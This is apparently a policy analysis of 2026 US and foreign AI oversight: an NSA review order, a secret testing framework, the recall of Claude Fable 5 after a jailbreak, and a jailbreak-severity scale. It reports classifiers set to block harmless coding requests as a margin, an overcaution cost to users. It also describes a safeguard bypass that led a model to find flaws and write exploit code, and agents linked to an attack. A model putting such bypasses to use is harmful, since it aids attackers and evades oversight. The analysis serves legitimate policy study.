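Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, said, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes his warning that developers can't see the benchmark or contest the result.

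The text largely supports him. It provides no appeal, and section 5 of the order rules out any right that a company could enforce in court. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn that its model had crossed the threshold.

In practice, though, the NSA has to run a model to test it. If a developer neither asked for a decision nor gave access, the agency could probably designate the model only after other people were using it, too late for early review to be useful. Although designation is compulsory, timely designation therefore depends largely on the developer's cooperation. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part.

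The label also carries no duties under the order, so a developer can withhold a covered model from the government without violating the order. Although the label marks a model as a possible danger, Section 2 also treats covered models as useful, since CISA's help for hospitals and banks can include access to them.

The last part of section 3 rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create such a requirement lawfully, and the order does not rely on an existing one. If so, the clause mostly restates the law. It also applies only to section 3 and does not limit the government's other powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to cut off access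 to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

Some critics had doubted from the start that the review was voluntary. In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order was really setting up an involuntary preapproval regime, and that events had confirmed this. The order allows developers to refuse access, but Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives called it risky to bypass the review, particularly if safety concerns emerged afterwards.

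### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), citing Politico, says that draft asked for access up to 90 days before release. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Tom's Hardware also mentions reports of an even earlier draft that would have made the review mandatory.

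David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the longer period, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. His argument holds if the government examines a nearly finished model while the developer completes its own checks. In the example above, a 90-day window would have opened on 3 July, when the model might still have been in training.

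A month is probably enough to run existing tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra solved UK AISI's hardest range in about five hours. It is too short to build a new test if a model does something unexpected, since UK AISI needed five months to build that range. The shorter window therefore makes it much more important that the NSA's benchmark is already good when a model arrives.

### What is known of the August framework

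Officials have confirmed little about the finished framework. On 3 August a White House official said that it was final and that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* quoted Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as saying publicly that the framework needed a "flexible" structure that encourages companies and the government to share information.

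The more specific details come from unnamed sources, and the accounts do not match exactly:

- **Models covered (reported).** Only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities qualify, Ramkumar's sources said. They expected this to include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not from Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX.
- **Open models (reported).** Models with downloadable weights are exempt. Ramkumar described an exemption for American open models, while the Straits Times' sources said that it also covers Chinese ones. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, suggest that price may matter too.
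- **Hosting (reported).** Secure environments will hold the models during the review, and several officials will have clearance to use them. The developer's own employees will face limits on using the model for the 30 days. These details come from The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report based on three sources.
- **Drafting (reported).** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. Sputnik Türkiye's *ABD, gelişmiş yapay zeka modelleri için yeni çerçeve hazırladı, ayrıntılar gizli tutuldu* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, again draws on Axios.

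The limit on employees is the least certain of these. The order contains no such rule, and keeping staff away from a model would interrupt the safety work developers do in the last weeks before release.

"State-of-the-art" describes a model relative to others, and Ramkumar's sources thought that companies and the White House might interpret the term differently. If the reports are right, a model could leave the category when rivals overtook it, without becoming any less dangerous. The order asks for a capability threshold, which would stay the same unless officials changed it. Officials could use the comparison to choose which models to test and the classified threshold to designate them, but none has explained this publicly. Three weeks after the briefing, DiMolfetta reported that the NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models.

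The order refers simply to "AI models", so the exemption for open models does not come from it. One practical reason for the exemption is that a voluntary American programme is unlikely to attract Moonshot, the Chinese company that released the powerful open model Kimi K3 in July. Another is that Cairncross wants to support open-source AI from American companies.

However, nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, so advance warning would be especially valuable. The exemption is less risky if UK AISI is right that open models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability, because officials would already have seen similar abilities in a closed model. If an open model took the lead, they would have no such preview. The Straits Times called the decision a setback for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

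Several people have since tried to get the framework published, but Conner found it still unreleased on 13 October. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government does not appear to have published an official text by early December.

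### The dispute over secrecy

Groups on both the left and the right want the White House to publish the framework. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) describes their campaign and points out that only big companies have read the rules. Officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that companies without a briefing might stay out of the review because they know too little about it.

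Critics are partly right that developers lack information about the threshold. A company can ask whether its model meets it, but the company has to approach the government first, and the order doesn't require officials to explain their answer. Only employees with security clearances could read a classified assessment.

Large developers also learn more than start-ups by asking officials. Suppose a company submits three models that score 40, 55 and 70 on its own hacking test. If officials designate only the last, the company can infer that the threshold probably corresponds to a score between 55 and 70. Later models can narrow the range. A start-up with one model learns only whether that model is above or below the threshold, and learns it late.

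Congress is in a different position because its committees can receive classified briefings, but the order does not require a report to Congress or anyone else. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* that lawmakers were attacking an "ad-hoc" strategy. Two Democratic senators were still asking in October how much influence companies had over the framework, according to Gold (2026) in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

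The public cannot check the rule, and the order is only partly responsible for this. Section 3(a) classifies the benchmarking process, but section 3(b) does not classify the framework, which covers access, protections and partners. The Blaze's claim that the whole framework is classified is therefore wrong if it was based on the order. According to Sputnik Türkiye, a White House official told Axios that the administration will not necessarily release information just because it is unclassified. So officials chose after the order to keep the framework secret, and they could release it without changing the order.

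One argument for secrecy is that a public benchmark would reveal what the government can detect and exploit. A commentary in Semafor argues that the guidelines' real use is to give the government a head start, which could help with both attack and defence and is worth keeping private. This is a good reason to hide the test tasks, because the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, and a realistic test might include flaws that it still uses. UK AISI can describe its practice networks more freely because it builds them for testing.

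The argument for classifying the threshold does not extend to the rest of the framework, because an attacker would gain little from learning when the 30 days start or how a utility can become a trusted partner. The review also creates a conflict of interest that secrecy makes harder to check. An agency that finds a software flaw while reviewing a model may want to exploit it, while the software's users need it fixed. The order creates a clearinghouse for repairs, but section 3 does not expressly require the NSA to send it the flaws found during a review.

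It is less clear whether officials could publish the threshold while keeping the test tasks secret. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay secret, and points to export controls, under which the government published limits such as the length of encryption keys but kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because anyone can count the bits in a key, whereas hacking ability has to be measured with a test. A public threshold for AI would have to describe the ability in words, for example "breaks into a well-defended company network without human help". Some doubtful cases would remain, but developers would still learn far more from that description than from the word "advanced".

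The Semafor commentary offers another defence, that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". On this view, officials' methods are so unsettled that publishing them would reveal almost nothing. The state of testing partly supports this, since small samples and unrealistic networks leave even careful evaluators unsure what a score means. But the order required officials to choose a threshold by August, and the White House reported that it had finished the framework on time, so they should have at least a provisional threshold. If the method is immature, publishing it could also help outsiders find its mistakes. Readers could allow for the misconfigured router in UK AISI's hardest range only because the institute disclosed it.

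Cairncross argued against formal regulation, saying it would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials completed the process. That may be a reason to avoid writing a threshold into law, but it is a weak reason to keep a voluntary framework private, because officials can revise and republish the framework at any time.

### The accord, the task force and the December deadlines

The administration took three further steps between September and December 2026. Each lists more dangers than the June order does, but none defines the point at which a model becomes a threat.

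On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Each company promises four layers of control:

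- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports.

The accord's controls cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They must also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The accord therefore covers what models tend to do, which the June order does not clearly address, as well as what they can do. The quoted promises make no exception for open models, so they apply to Nvidia's open models, which the August framework reportedly exempts. But they include no test score, level of ability or amount of harm, and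 they do not give the government access to anything.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its stated task was to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The period ends on 12 February 2027, counting from that meeting.

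The task force also decided to ask the president's science advisers to study the dangers of AI. The advisers are to examine biosecurity and dual-use applications, threats to computer systems and critical infrastructure, and "model control and accountability". Their report could supply the missing definition, especially for biology, which the June order does not cover. Only the report's subjects are public so far, and the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

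The task force is moving faster on incidents. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Officials would learn from these reports how models fail in practice, but the reports would arrive after something had gone wrong and would not determine which models to examine beforehand.

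On 3 December, officials and the six signatories set dates for carrying out the accord. By 31 December, the companies are to form internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have common standards to audit against. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, so the first shared definition of a dangerous capability could come from the developers.

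The December statement also contained a rare public judgement about danger. The government assessed that recent discoveries by American AI companies bearing on the security of current encryption "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The wording suggests that officials consider how soon a harm could arrive and how far it could spread, but the published accounts give no measure of either. The judgement also concerns discoveries already made. A developer whose next model could break one widely used cipher within a year could not tell from it whether to expect a request for delay.

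## The June 2026 restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Between 12 June and 9 July 2026, before the classified framework was ready, the Trump administration restricted models from two developers. It used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models already in use, and it asked OpenAI to limit an imminent release.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The safety of the public release therefore depended on Fable 5's safeguards.

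Anthropic's staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, which unlock only some behaviour, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

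Researchers at Amazon then found a prompting method that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. Accounts differ on how the government learned of this. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that an American company contacted senior officials, while according to Paubox, a company blog, Amazon published a report.

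The accounts also differ on a more important point, which is what the model did. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, the bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted abilities, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits. On 12 June, Anthropic described a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

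### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed letter", which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Anthropic immediately needed a licence to export the two models or give any foreign person access to them, including foreign nationals on its staff in the United States.

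The letter covered only foreign persons, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a Canadian working in Chicago also counted as a foreign person. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. This was a recall after release. Customers had already been using Fable 5 for three days, and attackers could have been too.

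Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

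Mayer Brown considered this a new use of both provisions. If the models were the controlled item, the department would be treating an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item.

The department also treated remote access as an export. A Fable 5 customer sends a request to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the model. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such access to software was not an export, and a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS the authority that the department relied on in its letter. Finally, the department used a provision about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict every foreign person. Mayer Brown did think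 that the models' reported hacking skills gave the underlying worry a factual basis.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The department has since withdrawn the licence requirement, so the courts may never rule on that argument.

### A return in two stages

On 26 June Lutnick signed a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Anti-Abuse, a website on online abuse. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if officials were mainly concerned about who could use the model, since they could check a list of infrastructure operators but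 not the general public.

The third letter, dated 30 June, stated that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days, which is also Cybersecurity News' count. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives 19 days. Fable 5's users regained access on 1 July, a day after the controls ended.

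Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that view also applied to the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the recall.

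Anthropic also announced four commitments:

- Designated government partners will get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify officials.
- It will supply staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard.

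It is unclear whether any of these was a condition of the withdrawal. Anthropic presented them as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The sentence that Cybersecurity News quotes from the third letter contains no conditions, but Anti-Abuse reports that Anthropic made commitments in a letter tied to the reversal. Another developer in the same position could not tell whether a better classifier would be enough or it would also have to offer the government early access.

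### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing its next models while Anthropic's models were offline. It showed officials its plans and what the models could do. They asked it to release them to a small group first, and on 26 June it announced a limited preview of three models: GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. The Information reported that chief executive Sam Altman told staff about the request on Wednesday of that week, but TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) gives the day as Friday.

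Accounts differ on who chose the first customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI only gave the government a list. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the government had to clear customers first. TechSpot reported that the administration approved customers case by case, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that around 20 organisations had government approval. None of these accounts gives the criteria for choosing customers.

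TechSpot attributed the request to concerns at the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Officials reportedly thought a staggered release would give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models. DW said the underlying fear was that advanced models would find software flaws that foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit.

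OpenAI rated Sol below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and parts of an exploit but did not build a complete working attack on its own. Yet on ExploitBench it was competitive with Mythos Preview, the model that had alarmed Washington in April, while producing only about a third as much output. Officials would have had reason to worry about Sol if they compared it with Mythos Preview, but not if they used OpenAI's Critical threshold. Nobody has said publicly which comparison they made.

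The request also went beyond the June order, which does not require a gap between the partners' access and general release. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models generally on 9 July, 13 days after the partners got access.

### What officials told the developers

The table shows what each developer or the public knew when the restriction began, and what had become public by the time it ended.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by 30 June | GPT-5.6, 26 June | GPT-5.6, by 9 July |
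|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | National security, without specifics; the legal basis concerns foreign military intelligence | Hacking through a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | None in OpenAI's statement; the press reported fears about software flaws | Foreign use of software flaws, according to the press |
| Threshold | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Evidence shown to the developer | Verbal only, according to Anthropic | Joint review of Amazon's report | None made public | None made public |
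| What would end the restriction | Not stated | A new classifier and two weeks of review, though perhaps not these alone | Not stated; OpenAI expected wider access within weeks | General release, with no published test |

On 12 June Anthropic had to infer the government's reasons because the letter gave no details of the concern. The company found a report that it believed was the basis for the directive and tested the findings. The specific harm and the remedy became clear only during the negotiations, and the threshold never became clear. The 99% figure measures how well Anthropic's fix worked, and no official has said that 95% would have been too low. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that "governments have no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak.

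The public evidence about GPT-5.6 is evidence that OpenAI gave the government. OpenAI demonstrated the models and published test results, but its statement doesn't mention any finding by officials that the company could have answered or corrected.

### Speed against explanation

Officials had good reasons to act quickly in June. The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's security partners, and according to Paubox, it convinced officials that serious jailbreaks were imminent. They could not know on the first day whether the technique worked only on simple flaws or would also unlock the abilities that Anthropic had kept from the public. If they waited and were wrong, a foreign intelligence service might find flaws that it could keep exploiting long after Anthropic withdrew the model. A recall could also work, because Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic could cut off.

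Anthropic answered that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic said it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass let through only requests within that margin. The tests are strong evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have done with the same technique. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the results, because it wanted to resume selling the model.

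Anthropic also argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every developer, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. This is a convincing objection to treating any jailbreak as grounds for recall. But the government never said that was its rule, so Anthropic had to guess which standard to argue against.

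The form of the restriction is harder to defend than its speed. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign spy, but would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The letter also cut off vetted defenders' access to Mythos 5, although the reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards. Urgency can justify a Friday evening shutdown before all the facts are known, but it does not explain why officials gave only verbal evidence, since they could have put their reasons in writing the following week.

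In the same statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI objected more broadly to holding back access and did not want this kind of "government access process" to become the long-term default, because it kept good tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It accepted the limit on GPT-5.6 as the fastest route to a wide release while officials worked out a repeatable procedure.

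### Whether this was licensing

On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration was lifting its restrictions on GPT-5.6. A White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that release decisions rest "entirely with the companies", that any testing or meetings are voluntary, and that the June order bars mandatory licensing.

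The administration imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not lawfully give a foreign person access without permission from the Commerce Department, and its own account refers to "the US government's approval" of Mythos 5's partial return. The order's clause against licensing did not prevent this, because the requirement came from export law. The requirement was narrower than a general licensing system because it applied to one company, began after release and formally concerned only foreign access.

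No law appears to have stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, so strictly it did not need a licence. But the request came while Anthropic's public model was still offline, and OpenAI knew that the Commerce Department could send it a similar letter. Critics who call the arrangement de facto licensing are describing this pressure. The disagreement over the first customers also affects how closely the arrangement resembled licensing. OpenAI kept control of its release if it only told officials who those customers were, but if officials approved each one, they were doing much of what a licensing authority does, without published criteria or a right of appeal.

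Mayer Brown suggested a more transparent way to use the same powers. Once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, the agency could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category in the export rules, to give developers a common understanding of the thresholds. This would be a formal licensing requirement rather than a de facto one, but companies could read the rule before planning a release.

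### A common scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is meant to supply the measure of severity that was missing in June. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. An assessor gives a jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. The first two in the table measure its severity, and the other two how likely people are to find and use it.

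| Forum's score | Anthropic's earlier term | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar abilities to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | An expert must steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
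| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | Takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A jailbreak that only helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little danger, even if anyone can find and use it, because criminals can already buy that service. A problem that scores zero still needs the developer's attention, but ordinary security practices should be enough to deal with it.

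The Forum's framework almost certainly grew out of the Fable 5 dispute. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic said the episode had shown the need for a common scale and that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In July it published the draft, which has the four measures in the table and an overall level from 0 to 4. The framework from the Forum, which Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded with OpenAI in 2023, uses the same four measures under slightly different names. Tom's Hardware called the two documents strikingly similar but had no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's.

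To score the June bypass on the scale, the two sides needed to settle how much capability it added. If other models could do everything in Amazon's report, as Anthropic found, the gain was zero, and under Anthropic's July draft the finding would have been classed as informational without further scoring. If the bypass unlocked the model's unrestricted abilities, as press reports suggested, the gain would have been 3 on the Forum's scale. With a shared scale, officials would still have had to find out which account was true, but they would have known to test it by giving the same tasks to other models, which they could have done in days.

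Both drafts measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same behaviour would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This approach is sensible for a single known flaw, but it has the same baseline problem as limits on added risk, because a jailbreak's rating falls as dangerous models spread.

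The draft also does not specify the jailbreak rating at which officials should demand a fix, limit access or order a recall. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes the draft as a way for developers and security researchers to decide which weaknesses to fix first. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

Even a finished version would have helped with only one of the two restrictions. OpenAI's statement on GPT-5.6 does not attribute the limited release to a jailbreak, and the reported concern was the models' capabilities. To assess those, officials would have needed a capability threshold, which the NSA and its partners were still developing when GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

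## Powers to hold back a model in the EU, the UK, China and US states

The Commerce Department used a power written for exports to withdraw Fable 5. The EU and China have laws that apply directly to AI models, Britain relies on agreements with developers, and California and New York mainly require developers to publish and report information. The table compares these approaches on four points.

| | What the developer provides | Who judges it | What permits a restriction | How the developer can contest it |
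|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A compute notice, a safety report at release, and whatever officials request | The Commission, through its AI Office | A measure being "necessary and appropriate", or an urgent risk plus an apparent breach of the AI Act | Written reply, then the EU courts |
| UK | Whatever it agrees to share | UK AISI | Nothing; the institute cannot restrict a model | No decision to contest |
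| China | A safety self-assessment and supporting documents | The Cyberspace Administration | Failure to meet the filing requirements, mostly on content | General administrative law |
| California, and New York from 2027 | Published safety policies and a report on each new model | State officials, largely after release | Nothing; officials can seek penalties | Defence in court |

### What the EU's AI Office receives

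Officials learn little about a model from the EU's compute notice. The first full account of its dangers is the Safety and Security Model Report, which developers promise to write when they sign the code of practice. The text of the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires the report to include:

- a detailed justification for why the model's risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
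- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using an evaluator;
- an outline of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months.

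The samples let officials check whether a developer scored its tests fairly. The six-month outline may be even more useful, because it covers abilities that don't exist yet. Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

However, the AI Office may have no time to read the report before release, because developers only have to provide it "by the time" they place the model on the market. If the office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a short interim report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report has to explain why the risks are acceptable, but it can leave out the test results.

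The office doesn't have to approve the report. Companies decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and then show that they have stayed below that level, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Officials can object that a company has set the level too high, but the code doesn't give them a figure to compare it with.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, twelve days after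 the attack ended.

### From a question to a recall

Three articles of the AI Act give the European Commission progressively stronger powers. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, although, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, full enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to check their compliance with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the possible fines. By contrast, the US government gave Anthropic no written reasons when the Commerce Department cut off its models in June.

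Article 92 allows the AI Office to run its own tests on a model after consulting the AI Board, a group of representatives from the member states. The Office can test a model to check compliance if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the EU's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. Under the panel's rules, an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority because it could have serious consequences for the developer.

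The access can include the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure. Officials can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also require the developer to turn off logs that would show what the officials are testing, which makes it harder for the company to train its next model to pass the tests.

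The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, but few people have the right skills, and many of them have worked for the companies. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer of the model being tested can object to the choice.

*Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, to introduce safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

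The requirement of a serious and substantiated concern applies only to safeguards. The clause on restriction and recall doesn't mention an evaluation or a level of concern, although these measures burden the developer much more. On a literal reading, the Commission needs stronger evidence to ask for a better classifier than to ask for the model to be withdrawn.

A court would probably not accept that reading in full, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. If a better classifier would solve the problem, it is hard to argue that a recall is necessary. But proportionality only requires the Commission to justify the measure it chooses. A developer still can't tell from that requirement whether, for example, breaking into a defended company network in three of ten attempts would be enough for a recall.

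Under the same article, the Commission can also avoid a formal measure by holding a "structured dialogue" with the developer, accepting a promise of new safeguards and making that promise binding. The Fable 5 dispute ended similarly, with a new classifier and several commitments, but under the EU procedure a formal decision would specify which commitments settled the matter.

### The urgent route

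The ordinary steps could take months, but in emergencies the procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". This is the closest the EU comes to a power to block a release.

The Commission can use the urgent route only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds, on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has infringed the Act. A company that forgot to file a report for a harmless model would meet only the second condition. A more worrying case is a developer that assessed its model carefully, reported everything and still built something dangerous, because the Commission would need to identify a breach before it could use the urgent route.

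Officials might argue that releasing such a model breaches the duty to mitigate systemic risk. That argument depends on how much mitigation the law requires, which the code largely leaves developers to decide. Officials would have a much easier case against a company that broke its own published threshold than against one that set a lenient threshold and stayed within it.

A developer could also challenge the power's legal basis. The regulation is an implementing act, a lower form of EU law that fills in the details of a statute, and the articles it rests on authorise rules for evaluations and fines. PPC Land described the draft as procedural and said it created no new substantive obligations. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already covers restrictions and that the regulation only speeds them up. But the objection has some basis, because Article 93 allows the Commission to "request"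 a measure, while the regulation allows it to "order" one.

### Fines, hearings and courts

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request to withdraw a model. The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, and €15 million for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million. A large company might find the fine cheaper than losing the European market for several months, though it would also have to consider further penalties and its reputation.

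Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The developer can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed, while a few named outside lawyers and experts can usually see the whole file. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, told the Commission in April that the draft rules needed "significant improvements" (*Consultation Response*, 2026).

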